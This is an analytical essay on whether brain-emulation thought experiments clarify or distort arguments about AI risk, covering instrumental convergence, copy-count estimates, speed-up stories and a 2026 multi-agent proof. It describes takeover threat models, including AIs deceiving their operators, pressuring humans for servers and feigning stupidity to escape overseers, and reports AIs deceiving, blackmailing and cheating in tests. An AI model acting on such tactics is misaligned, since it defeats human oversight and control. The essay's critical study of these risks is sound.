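# Whether brain emulation makes AI risk arguments clearer or misleadingly anthropomorphic

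## What is a brain emulation, and why does it appear in arguments about AI risk?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into a computer. The copy, also called an upload, would be a software model detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but the idea comes up in debates about whether advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity. People who think it could sometimes ask sceptics to imagine an upload that thinks a thousand times faster than the original person and can copy itself at will. Sceptics already know roughly what a human mind can do, so they need no technical background to see why such an upload might be hard to control. People disagree about whether the example is a good guide to the risks of AI, since the AI systems that companies build are not copies of anyone.

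### How an emulation would work

The standard account of brain emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap that divides the job into three steps. Engineers would first scan a brain, which in practice means fixing the tissue chemically, cutting it into thin sections and imaging each one at a resolution of a few nanometres. Software would then turn the images into a model by tracing each cell, finding the synapses where cells connect, and estimating how each part behaves. Finally, a computer would run the model along with a simulated body, and perhaps simulated surroundings, to give the brain something to sense and act on.

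This procedure doesn't require a theory of how thinking works. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a complete enough inventory of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, would be sufficient. Intelligence would then emerge whether or not the builders understood it. The main assumption they acknowledge is scale separation, which means that somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which the particulars don't matter. If there is no such level, emulation is infeasible. Most people at the workshop guessed that it lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemical concentrations inside cells.

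The term is "emulation" rather than "simulation" because an emulation reproduces the internal causes of a system's outward results, while a simulation reproduces only the results. Sandberg and Bostrom formalize the distinction. Suppose a brain has a state $x(t)$ that changes under inputs $I$ according to some dynamics $f$, so that $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and produces outputs $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A second system, with dynamics $F$ and output rule $G$, simulates the brain if it starts from a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if $F = f$ as well, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track its original exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's error need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

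*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical large language model trained on one person's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the diarist's brain.

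Good imitation is therefore weak evidence of a similar underlying mechanism. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a nematode worm to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a real fly, but the team called it "biologically meaningless". Trained systems are AIs, such as language models, whose abilities and tendencies come from adjusting a neural network on data and feedback. Similarly, they can sound like people without working like them.

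Zanichelli and colleagues describe models of worm and fly nervous systems that reproduce some behaviours and circuit activity. They describe no case of anyone recording more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, spike by spike. Scientists quoted in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) put full fly and zebrafish emulations three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented the largest brain map to date, of a fruit fly, in September 2026. When videos of "fly brains" playing video games then spread, Mineault looked at the code and explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody had uploaded a fly.

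### The basic argument for catastrophic risk

Emulation usually plays a supporting part in a larger argument. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, wrote that argument out in order to look for holes in it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction). With the final stage split in two, it goes like this:

1. People build AI systems that are more capable than any human and that pursue goals. Such systems are worth money, because a user can hand over an objective and leave the strategy to the machine. Training may also produce them when nobody intends it.
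2. The systems' goals are misaligned, which is to say that they differ from what the makers or users want. Nobody knows a procedure that reliably gives a powerful system a specific goal, and a goal that serves well for a time, such as maximising a company's revenue, could do great damage once the system pursuing it has enough influence.
3. The systems gain power. This could happen fast, through technological and strategic abilities far beyond any person's, or slowly, as greater intelligence wins them a growing share of resources.
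4. Humans lose control of the future, which then goes very badly by human standards.

The argument that an AI with misaligned goals would try to seize power rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The idea comes partly from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A system trying to bring about some outcome will usually do better with more energy, money and computing power, and worse if somebody switches it off. This is true even if the system has no lust for power or fear of death. Grace gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could get what they want if everything were a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they are probably rivals.

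The strength of this argument depends on what sort of agent the system is. The inference is clearest for a utility maximiser, an agent that always takes the action that scores best on one fixed measure of how the world should go. Even then, Grace allows exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is easy to satisfy or one that cares only about the near future. Many useful machines might not be maximisers. Grace imagines a household robot made of an enormous number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could keep a house tidy for years without looking for new ways to do it or acquiring anything. The second step also has a gap. Humans differ from one another in their values, so some mismatch between an AI's goals and any given person's must be tolerable, but nobody knows how much.

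An uploaded human seems to help with some of this. People clearly make plans, and money and staying alive are useful to people with very different plans. An upload would inherit these traits from the person it was copied from. It would also be software, and 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers tackling global problems, suggests in *Whole brain emulation* that emulations might exceed human capabilities because they could be copied and run faster. The philosopher David Chalmers has used emulation to argue for the more basic claim that machines with human-level intelligence are possible.

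However, a listener can reach the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. They might agree that an upload would try to take over on the grounds that people hate captivity, or that some people enjoy dominating others. Instrumental convergence doesn't depend on either motive, so a listener persuaded this way hasn't really understood the argument.

### Forecast, safety proposal, explanation

People bring up emulation for at least three purposes, and an objection to one of them may leave the others untouched.

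Some people offer brain emulation as a forecast. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* concerns minds that greatly exceed human performance in nearly every area that matters. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom counted emulation among several routes to such a mind and thought the necessary technologies attainable by very roughly the middle of the century. Artificial intelligence has since advanced much faster. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the discussion forum LessWrong, places human emulation after artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most mental work). It estimates that a single emulation running at ordinary human speed would need between 10,000 and 40,000 high-end AI chips. The first uploads would then be slow and expensive, nearly the opposite of those in the thought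 experiment.

Others propose emulation as a safety measure, hoping that a mind copied from a decent person would be easier to trust than one trained from scratch. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons in favour: an emulation would probably inherit its original's motives, people have long experience of understanding other people, and emulations of simpler animals would come first and give some warning. But human motives include selfishness and cruelty, and they might not last in so strange an environment. Research towards emulation might also teach engineers how to build less safe brain-inspired AI. Society might also have to survive two dangerous transitions, one when emulations arrived and another when something more capable followed.

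The subject here is the explanatory use of brain emulation, in which a speaker asks the audience to suppose that an upload exists, judge what it could do, and apply part of that judgement to AI systems of a different kind. Because the upload is only hypothetical, slow progress in brain scanning and the price of chips are not objections. Forecasts and safety proposals about emulations are at least about emulations, but the explanation is meant to inform people about trained systems. It fails if the audience based its judgement on features that trained systems lack.

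### Intuition pumps and anthropomorphism

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called thought experiments that work this way intuition pumps. An intuition pump is a short story that makes its conclusion feel obvious without deriving it step by step. Dennett coined the term in 1980 in a reply to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle took this to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. Dennett thought some intuition pumps were excellent, but he also thought a bad one could persuade people through details they had hardly noticed.

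Daniel Dennett's advice, which he credited to Douglas Hofstadter, was to treat a thought experiment as a device with knobs and turn every one, changing each detail to see whether the intuition survives. If it does, that detail didn't matter. If the intuition disappears, it depended on that detail, and we have to ask whether the argument is entitled to rely on it.

Stories about a dangerous upload can vary in how much faster than a biological human it thinks, how many copies exist, who was emulated, what access it has to the outside world, how its keepers treat it, and what it wants. A single upload running at normal speed is a clever person without a body, and most people would presumably not find it very alarming. So at least some of the alarm in the usual version comes from speed and number. An argument about AI risk can legitimately include both, because software can have these advantages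 whatever kind of mind it runs. The upload's goals are harder to justify including, because they are implicitly based on human goals.

Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, defines anthropomorphism as ascribing human qualities to non-human things and argues that it is a fallacy with two forms. A driver who says "My car is angry at me" makes a factual error, because the car has no anger. Someone who decides that a robot is friendly because it waved makes an inferential error, because a wave is too little evidence even if the robot is friendly. Placani adds that non-humans can in principle have human characteristics, and that the fallacy is attributing these characteristics mistakenly or without support.

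A comparison with humans can therefore be sound, provided there are grounds for thinking that the machine has the feature on which the conclusion depends. An AI could run as a thousand copies because it is software. But being software does not imply that it would want revenge on the people who shut it in, so anyone who claims this needs some evidence about the system in question. Goals are a harder case. If current AI lacks human-like beliefs and desires, as Placani claims, then it also lacks human-like agency. But the basic argument does not require human-like agency. Grace describes a spectrum from a thermostat to a system that would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. A system at the far end would be dangerous whether or not it wanted anything in the way a person does.

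There are three main objections to explaining AI risk through emulation. The first is that the comparison encourages people to attribute human psychology to an AI, and so to fear ambition or resentment that it may not have. The second is that it hides how alien an AI could be, because an emulated mind is human, while a trained system may work quite differently inside even when it talks like a person. The third is that it supplies the wrong threat model (an account of what could cause harm, by what route, and which safeguards would help), since precautions suited to a brilliant human prisoner may do little about a system whose faults come from its training.

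## Which parts of the case for AI risk does an emulation make easier to accept?

An emulation helps most with two claims in the basic argument. One is that a machine could have the full range of human mental abilities, which Grace's version assumes in its first step. The other is that such machines could gain power over humanity by running in large numbers. An emulation helps least with the claim that their goals would be misaligned.

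### Can a machine match a human mind?

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) set out the argument from emulation in three premises. He uses "AI" to mean an artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be AI within centuries, barring what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to prevent it.

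The claim that the brain is a machine comes from biology, since every organ seems to consist of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways, and the brain looks like no exception. If computers can simulate physics at the smallest scale to any desired accuracy, they can emulate the brain, because simulating a machine's smallest parts closely enough amounts to emulating the machine. Chalmers also cites the general progress of science. The last premise is nearly true by definition, since a successful emulation would behave roughly as the original does, and the original is intelligent.

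This reasoning supports the claim that emulation is possible in principle much better than the claim that it will happen soon. Nobody could plausibly assemble enough computing power to simulate every particle in a brain, so the timetable depends on a coarser model being good enough, which is the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. Only the possibility matters for explaining AI risk, though.

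Several philosophers have denied premises of Chalmers's argument. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that human minds are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose thought the brain relied on quantum processes that no algorithm reproduces, and Hubert Dreyfus denied that thinking consists of following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers thinks these objections fail, but that his argument could survive even if they succeeded, because an AI need not be a conventional computer program. If brains use some unusual physical process, engineers could in principle build devices that use it too.

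John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers responds by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, arguing that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The same reply works for AI risk, but it doesn't answer the objection that something non-physical steers the brain and that no engineer could reproduce it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this view but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

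The emulation argument is useful to a speaker because a sceptic can reject it only by denying one of a few premises, each of which is hard to deny. Chalmers also gives a separate argument for the same conclusion: evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Neither argument implies that the methods AI companies use will produce human-level intelligence.

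### Can emulation lead beyond human level?

Emulation helps less with the many accounts of AI risk in which the dangerous system is far more intelligent than any person. Chalmers writes "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He argues that AI would soon lead to AI+ if people built it by an extendible method, meaning one they could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible because, as Chalmers points out, doing it better doesn't guarantee more intelligent children.

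Emulation may be a limited route to greater intelligence, because once a copy of a brain is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Running the copy on a faster computer doesn't count as making it more intelligent either, since Chalmers treats speed and intelligence separately. Emulation might still help people find another method, which would then have to produce the increase in intelligence. Large clusters of emulated researchers might design AI+ (Chalmers's term for AI above human level), engineers might modify emulated brains, and brain models might teach scientists how thinking works.

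Engineers can improve a machine learning system's learning algorithm or train it for longer. Trained systems therefore have a clearer path past human level than uploads do, and a listener who pictures an upload may underestimate them. Getting from there to superintelligence requires a further assumption, that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10 percent gain led to a 5 percent gain in the next generation and 2.5 percent in the one after, progress would fade out. Copying brains doesn't show whether gains would stay proportionate or shrink in this way.

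### From digital people to a population of AIs

An argument that requires only human-level minds avoids this difficulty. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took a step towards one in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes. He asked readers to imagine a world of "digital people", mainly uploads living in virtual environments.

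Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* explains digital people with the example of a late-1990s football video game, in which a crude version of the player Jerry Rice runs, catches and drops the ball. In the example, the designers keep improving the game until the character gives interviews, jokes with his virtual children and files his virtual taxes exactly as Rice would. A company could hire such a digital person for any job that people do by email or video call. Because software can be copied perfectly, Karnofsky thought digital people could affect the economy even more than a machine for duplicating people. He had argued that such a machine might make the economy double every year or month instead of every few decades.

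Karnofsky wrote in the FAQ that thinking about digital people helps people form intuitions about how productive and powerful advanced AI could be. He added that digital people need not be copies of actual brains.

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky kept the previous year's idea of copying minds but replaced the simulated people with AI systems that can do whatever a human could do while working remotely from a computer. Earlier writers, including Bostrom, had stressed abilities vastly beyond human ones, such as inventing new weapons or manipulating people with great skill. Karnofsky argues that even AIs of ordinary human ability would be a problem, because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources. To keep motives out of the discussion, he supposes that people keep building AIs that coordinate against humanity "for some weird reason".

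Karnofsky still uses a comparison with humans. He asks readers to picture a rapidly growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as many as there are on Earth, who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most readers would presumably find this alarming, even though it involves no brain scans.

Karnofsky grants that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the servers, but he expects a large population of them to find a way round this. They might persuade or threaten human allies into renting servers for them, or deceive the company that runs them into thinking its machines were still doing its work. Human fugitives and fraudsters already do similar things, so the scenario doesn't require superhuman ability. It does require the copies to cooperate with one another, and whether they would is a separate question.

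### How many copies?

The size of this population comes from a simple division. Developers use far more computation to train a system than to run it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already have the machines to run a great many copies. Suppose training takes $T$ operations in total and one copy needs $r$ operations per second. The number of copy-years (one copy running for one year) is then

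$$N = \frac{T}{r \times Y}$$

where $Y$ is the number of seconds in a year, about $3.16 \times 10^7$.

Karnofsky uses $T = 10^{30}$ and $r = 10^{14}$. Dividing $T$ by $r$ gives $10^{16}$ seconds of running time, or about 320 million years, which he rounds to 300 million. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, which would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

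Both inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used biological comparisons to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. Karnofsky's notes explain that he chose values consistent with such AI arriving fairly soon, around 2036. His running cost is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. A higher running cost shrinks the population in proportion, if training stays at $10^{30}$ operations:

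| Operations per second for one copy | Where the figure comes from | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{14}$ | Karnofsky's assumption | about 320 million |
| $10^{15}$ | Central estimate in Cotra's report | about 32 million |
| $10^{16}$ | Ten times the central estimate | about 3 million |
| $10^{22}$ | High-end estimate for matching a human brain, cited in the FAQ | about 3 |

Three million tireless experts would be at least as numerous as the US armed forces, including reserves, but they would initially make up less than 0.1% of the world's working-age people. The argument would then depend on the copies increasing their numbers by earning money to rent more hardware and finding ways to run on less of it.

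However, varying only the computing power needed to run a network is a little misleading. Training consists largely of running the network on examples and adjusting it afterwards, so a network that takes a hundred times more computing power to run will take roughly a hundred times more to train on the same examples, and the number of copy-years will hardly change. That number mostly reflects how much experience the system needed in order to learn. If training took the equivalent of millions of years of experience, the same computing power can supply millions of years of work. Karnofsky expects the central assumptions in Cotra's report to give a larger population than his own do, even though each copy would take more computing power to run.

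None of this applies to an upload. Engineers would make one by scanning a person who had already done the learning, so finishing the first upload wouldn't leave anybody with an enormous training cluster to fill with copies. If the LessWrong memo is right about how many chips each would need, the first uploads would also be few. Imagining a copied human therefore leads people to a sound conclusion about trained systems, but the figure of hundreds of millions of copies comes from the compute needed for training, which the comparison leaves out.

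### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses a similar picture but deliberately leaves out the brain. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He gave uploaded minds as an example of the science-fiction baggage that makes people take discussions of advanced AI less seriously.

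The phrase summarises Amodei's definition of a model, probably similar in form to today's language models, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and it carries out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. The machines that trained it can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human, and the copies can work separately or together. Karnofsky makes the same point about reusing the training hardware, but Amodei imagines fewer and much cleverer minds.

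In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei turned the same definition into a thought experiment about risk. He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, appears somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about. The country might be hostile, but Amodei also considers dangers that are missing from a story about a rebellious upload. Terrorists might use the geniuses as mercenaries. A dictator might have built the country to seize power. Even a peaceful country could put huge numbers of people elsewhere out of work.

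Amodei's country of geniuses doesn't rely on neuroscience, but it still presents AIs as people. Real countries have rivalries and ambitions, and readers may assume that this one does too. Amodei warns that the analogy is imperfect because the geniuses' motives could be anything from completely obedient to "strange and alien". He also assumes abilities far above human level, which an argument from brain copying can't justify.

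### Could so many copies do anything useful?

One reason to doubt the head counts is that identical copies have identical skills. A hundred million copies of a good accountant couldn't design a computer chip until at least one had learned how, but that one could then be copied. Karnofsky suggested that a digital person could make hundreds of copies to try different ways of gaining a skill, then copy the most successful one. Amodei similarly imagines groups of copies that developers have fine-tuned, or trained a little further, for particular jobs.

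The amount of retraining needed therefore depends on the number of specialities and hardly at all on the number of copies. If, for illustration, an economy needs a thousand specialities and each takes a hundred parallel attempts lasting five years, retraining would take 500,000 copy-years. That is under 0.2 percent of Karnofsky's 320 million, though it would be about a sixth of 3 million. Retraining would also take five calendar years, unless the copies thought faster than people do.

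Running costs are a more serious constraint. According to the FAQ, a computer capable of $10^{14}$ operations per second cost about $10,000 in 2021. Karnofsky's starting population would need around 320 million of these, which would cost roughly $3 trillion at that price. He answers that the developer would already have access to computing power on this scale, having just used it to train the system, and that skilled copies could earn the money to rent more. Renting more works only while a copy earns more than it costs to run. At the high-end estimate of $10^{22}$ operations per second, the hardware for one mind would have cost about $1 trillion, more than any salary would cover.

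It's also hard to see how anyone could put hundreds of millions of new experts to work within a year. Somebody has to decide what they should do and check that they have done it. A new drug still needs clinical trials, a factory and a regulator's approval. Amodei treats this as a question about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more intelligence helps when other things are scarce. An air force with no planes left gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Cells grow at their own pace, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and clever physicists can't choose between theories without data.

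Amodei expects AI to get around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing faster experimental methods. He also notes that an AI with bad goals might not respect legal and social constraints, so bureaucracy would slow a hostile population less than a helpful one. Physical delays would affect both, since robots and weapons take time to build. I think this objection makes a very sudden takeover less likely, more than it does takeover in general. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but is not sure people would react in time, because revolutions can also go from quiet to open fighting quickly.

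### What large teams of agents have already done

In September 2026, a much smaller population of this kind solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks independently using tools such as a code interpreter) proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started work. Software then took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and verify it.

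All the agents ran on one internal model, which OpenAI's staff replaced with a further-trained version partway through. The staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem instead of retraining separate copies as specialists. Some groups tried to prove that the equations always have well-behaved solutions, others tried to prove that they don't, and agents within a group exchanged messages. At least in mathematics, then, copies of one system can divide up hard work through instructions and messages alone.

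The cost was modest too. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported OpenAI's estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. Simon Willison, a software developer, got the same figure by applying the public prices of another OpenAI model to all the text the agents produced, including their work on other problems. The work on Navier–Stokes accounted for a little over two fifths of that text, or about $6.5 million. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, that would be about $7 per agent per hour. OpenAI's own costs may have been quite different.

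The example is also limited evidence for the larger argument. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about 100 years of work, while Karnofsky's scenario involves about three million times as much. The agents' task was mathematics, which requires no factories or clinical trials, and a computer could check the result. The agents also had human managers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* described them as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Those mathematicians chose the problem, moved agents onto it from other projects and passed the most useful ideas from group to group.

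Credit is also disputed. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, which used a similar approach on a related problem. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen that work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models. The answer would affect how original the agents' work was, but not the fact that thousands of them worked together productively.

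For someone who doubts that copies of an AI could work as a large organisation, this is now a better example than an upload. It happened, it involves the kind of system people are worried about, and it doesn't encourage anyone to imagine a human personality inside the machine. An emulation is still useful against the claim that some ability will always be beyond machines. A working copy of a politician could presumably win allies or run a government, which we can't infer about software from its ability to prove theorems. But only evidence about trained systems can settle whether they will learn to do these things.

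### Misaligned goals

Neither Karnofsky nor Amodei uses the picture of a huge digital population to argue that AIs will have misaligned goals. Karnofsky assumes such goals for the sake of argument. He thinks that anyone who accepts that AIs could defeat humanity should already be worried, since very few things could end civilisation even if they tried. That seems a good reason to examine the goals of such systems closely, but it is not evidence of what those goals will be.

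Amodei thinks his imaginary country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and he says the key question is whether it would. To answer that, he looks at how real AI systems behave. Developers have seen deception, blackmail and cheating in tests, and they can't reliably predict what training will produce. Amodei takes this as evidence of a real danger, but he rejects the view that training inevitably makes an AI seek power. An upload could not have provided this evidence, because it would never have gone through the training that causes these problems.

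Imagining an upload can even make the danger harder to understand. Karnofsky's example of a bad outcome is a world run by AIs that don't value beauty or try to prevent suffering. An uploaded person would probably care about both, at least a little. Someone who imagines an upload in charge is likely to think of a dictatorship, which is frightening but familiar. A world organised around goals no human has ever had is much harder to picture, and starting from a human mind doesn't make it easier.

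## What do stories about a sped-up human mind show?

An emulation could also run faster than the brain it came from. Several stories about AI risk include this feature but leave out the brain scan. The reader imagines either being a human mind on a fast computer or seeing other people as such a mind would. The speed-up, or how many times faster the digital mind thinks than a biological human, ranges in these stories from about a hundred to tens of billions. Few people would defend the largest figures as predictions, so it matters which conclusions depend on them.

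### Humanity as the fast mind

An early example is *That Alien Message* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on superintelligent AI. It is set on a version of Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one at a time, and the changes reach Earth exactly one second apart. Each star gets brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, so each supplies one binary digit. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 digits (roughly half a megabyte).

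The digits form a grid. A second grid arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. Physicists work out that each grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expect. To avoid fooling themselves, they sometimes show clever students only the first 32 rows of a grid and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

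Thousands of years later, people realise that they are watching a video in which tentacled aliens hold up objects and try to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that their universe is a simulation on an alien computer and that the aliens are not very intelligent. They want to get out, so they pretend to be stupid while they study the aliens' psychology. They persuade the aliens to connect them to the alien internet, break into the aliens' computers, work out their equivalent of protein chemistry and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines. All of this takes half a billion years for humanity but only three days for the aliens.

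Yudkowsky's moral is more about evidence than speed. He accepts the objection that limited data restricts what any mind can deduce, however clever, but thinks the limit is far higher than people assume. On average, one binary digit can at most halve the remaining uncertainty, so $n$ digits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from $2^n$ equally likely ones. Even a repetitive message of four million digits could distinguish among a great many hypotheses. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

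That limit applies to an ideal reasoner with infinite computing power, which could test every hypothesis that a computer can express. It is a good reason to think that humans fall far short of what is possible, but it doesn't show how close a real machine would get to the limit. The physicists in the story succeed because Yudkowsky wrote them that way. Trained systems have so far become capable in almost the opposite way, by learning from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

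Humanity in the story is also fast, numerous and unusually clever, so it is hard to tell which advantage explains the escape. If we follow Dennett's advice and change them one at a time, intelligence seems to matter less than the reader might think. People with an average IQ of 100 would make slower progress, but they would still have half a billion years to make it. If they kept their intelligence but thought only as fast as the aliens, they would have three days to learn an alien language and invent a new technology.

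The 2008 text gives humanity little reason to leave the simulation, beyond a remark that so much power and so much stupidity seem a dangerous combination. In *That Alien Message – The Animation*, a 2024 video version which Arthur Frost adapted and Yudkowsky reviewed, humanity has a clearer reason to leave, because the aliens could switch off the simulation at any time. This makes the story a better explanation of AI risk, because the motive is now an example of instrumental convergence.

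### A person in a box

Yudkowsky told a smaller version in a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He asked Fridman to imagine being the mind in the box, connected to the internet of an alien civilisation. Fridman would be cleverer than the aliens, think much faster than they do, and want their world to be different. Yudkowsky asked how he would go about changing it.

Yudkowsky kept bringing the conversation back after Fridman moved it elsewhere. Some listeners who discussed the episode on LessWrong found the exchange painful. One suggested that Yudkowsky should have offered a few possible plans to choose from, because many people struggle to invent one on the spot. Putting the listener inside the box has a practical weakness, because someone who can't think of a good escape may decide that there isn't one.

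Seeing the situation from inside the box does help correct a common mistake. People who imagine guarding an AI tend to picture a prisoner who acts no faster than they do, which gives them time to respond to every trick. Fridman is so much faster than his alien guards that he could spend what felt like weeks on a single reply and they would notice only a brief pause.

Another listener thought the interview lacked a proper explanation of instrumental convergence. The boxed Fridman disagrees with the aliens before the story begins, so a newcomer might conclude that an AI would also need a grievance before it became dangerous.

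Later in the interview, Yudkowsky used a similar story for a different purpose. When Fridman suggested that an AI trained on human writing might have something deeply human in it, Yudkowsky imagined himself in a distant galaxy among aliens much stupider than he is. He might learn to predict and imitate them very well, but that would not make him one of them.

### People who look like statues

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, spent about twelve years explaining AI risk to people inside and outside academia before settling on a comparison with slow-motion film. People often asked for a single story of how AI could go wrong. When they heard one, they thought of a way to prevent that particular disaster and stopped worrying until they heard another. Critch therefore wanted to start with something more general.

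Critch's method is to stop the conversation and play a slow-motion video of people on a railway platform, filmed from an arriving train. The people hardly move. Critch then asks the listener to imagine advanced AI making decisions all over the world for one calendar year, 10 million times faster than humans, so that the year would feel to it like 10 million years. People would be nearly stationary by comparison, like plants or rocks, and the machines could take them apart for fuel or carbon. The listener has to explain how humanity would survive that year.

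Critch reported trying the comparison on about 30 people and showing the video to roughly half. Everyone seemed more thoughtful afterwards, and those who saw the video seemed to spend considerably longer thinking of what could go wrong themselves. These impressions are weak evidence, because Critch both made the argument and judged its effect, didn't describe choosing at random who saw the video, and had no group that heard a different argument of the same length. A misleading picture can also make people think hard, so their thoughtfulness doesn't show that the comparison is accurate.

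The footage shows a much smaller speed-up than the claim it illustrates. Critch described it as slowed by around 100 times. One commenter calculated from the frame rates that the true figure was probably 26, which would mean the train took a plausible 4.6 seconds to stop. At a speed-up of 10 million, two minutes of video would cover 12 millionths of a second and would look like a still image.

### How much faster?

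The speed-up in *That Alien Message* follows from its two durations:

$$\frac{5 \times 10^8 \text{ years} \times 365 \text{ days per year}}{3 \text{ days}} \approx 6 \times 10^{10}$$

In the animation, a million human years pass in barely three alien hours, a speed-up of about 3 billion times. Critch's figure of 10 million seems to come from dividing the speed of a computer chip, about a billion cycles per second (1 GHz), by the rate at which a brain cell can fire, about 100 times per second. Yudkowsky used a lower figure, 10,000, in a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless (*Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, 2023).

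| Source of the figure | Speed-up | One minute outside feels like | One year outside feels like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's upper figure for advanced AI | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 100 years |
| Bankless session | 10,000 | 1 week | 10,000 years |
| Critch's comparison | 10 million | 19 years | 10 million years |
| The animation | about 3 billion | about 6,000 years | about 3 billion years |
| *That Alien Message* | about 60 billion | about 116,000 years | about 60 billion years |

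The ratio of 1 GHz to 100 Hz compares the parts of a chip and a brain, and is a poor guide to how fast either one thinks. A chip may need many cycles to do what one brain cell does in a single firing, and a mind needs many cells. Commenters on Critch's proposal pointed out that in 2022 modern hardware struggled to label the objects in 60 images per second, even with models much smaller than the ones people feared. Running a whole mind millions of times faster would also produce a lot of heat. The 100 Hz figure for the brain is uncertain too, since cells that help locate sounds keep time to within a few millionths of a second.

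A mind might get some of the benefit of speed without running all of itself fast. One commenter suggested that it could write small, fast programs that handle urgent work and call on the slower full mind when necessary. Flies, for example, dodge human hands with tiny brains that run quickly. But the stories depend on fast planning, and this approach gives only fast reactions.

A critic of the 10 million figure thought that a speedup of 100 times was entirely plausible and that the argument mostly held at that speed. That seems right, since a century of thought per calendar year would still be an enormous advantage in any contest that depended on planning. Another commenter considered the slower side, imagining a war, or a competition between two firms, in which one side could act on only four days each year.

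### Waiting for the physical world

A century of thought is not a century of progress, though, because a mind that thinks 100 times faster can't make a train arrive any sooner. Computer engineers have a formula for this called Amdahl's law. Suppose thinking makes up a share $p$ of the time a task takes, and waiting for the physical world makes up the rest. If thinking becomes $s$ times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

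$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

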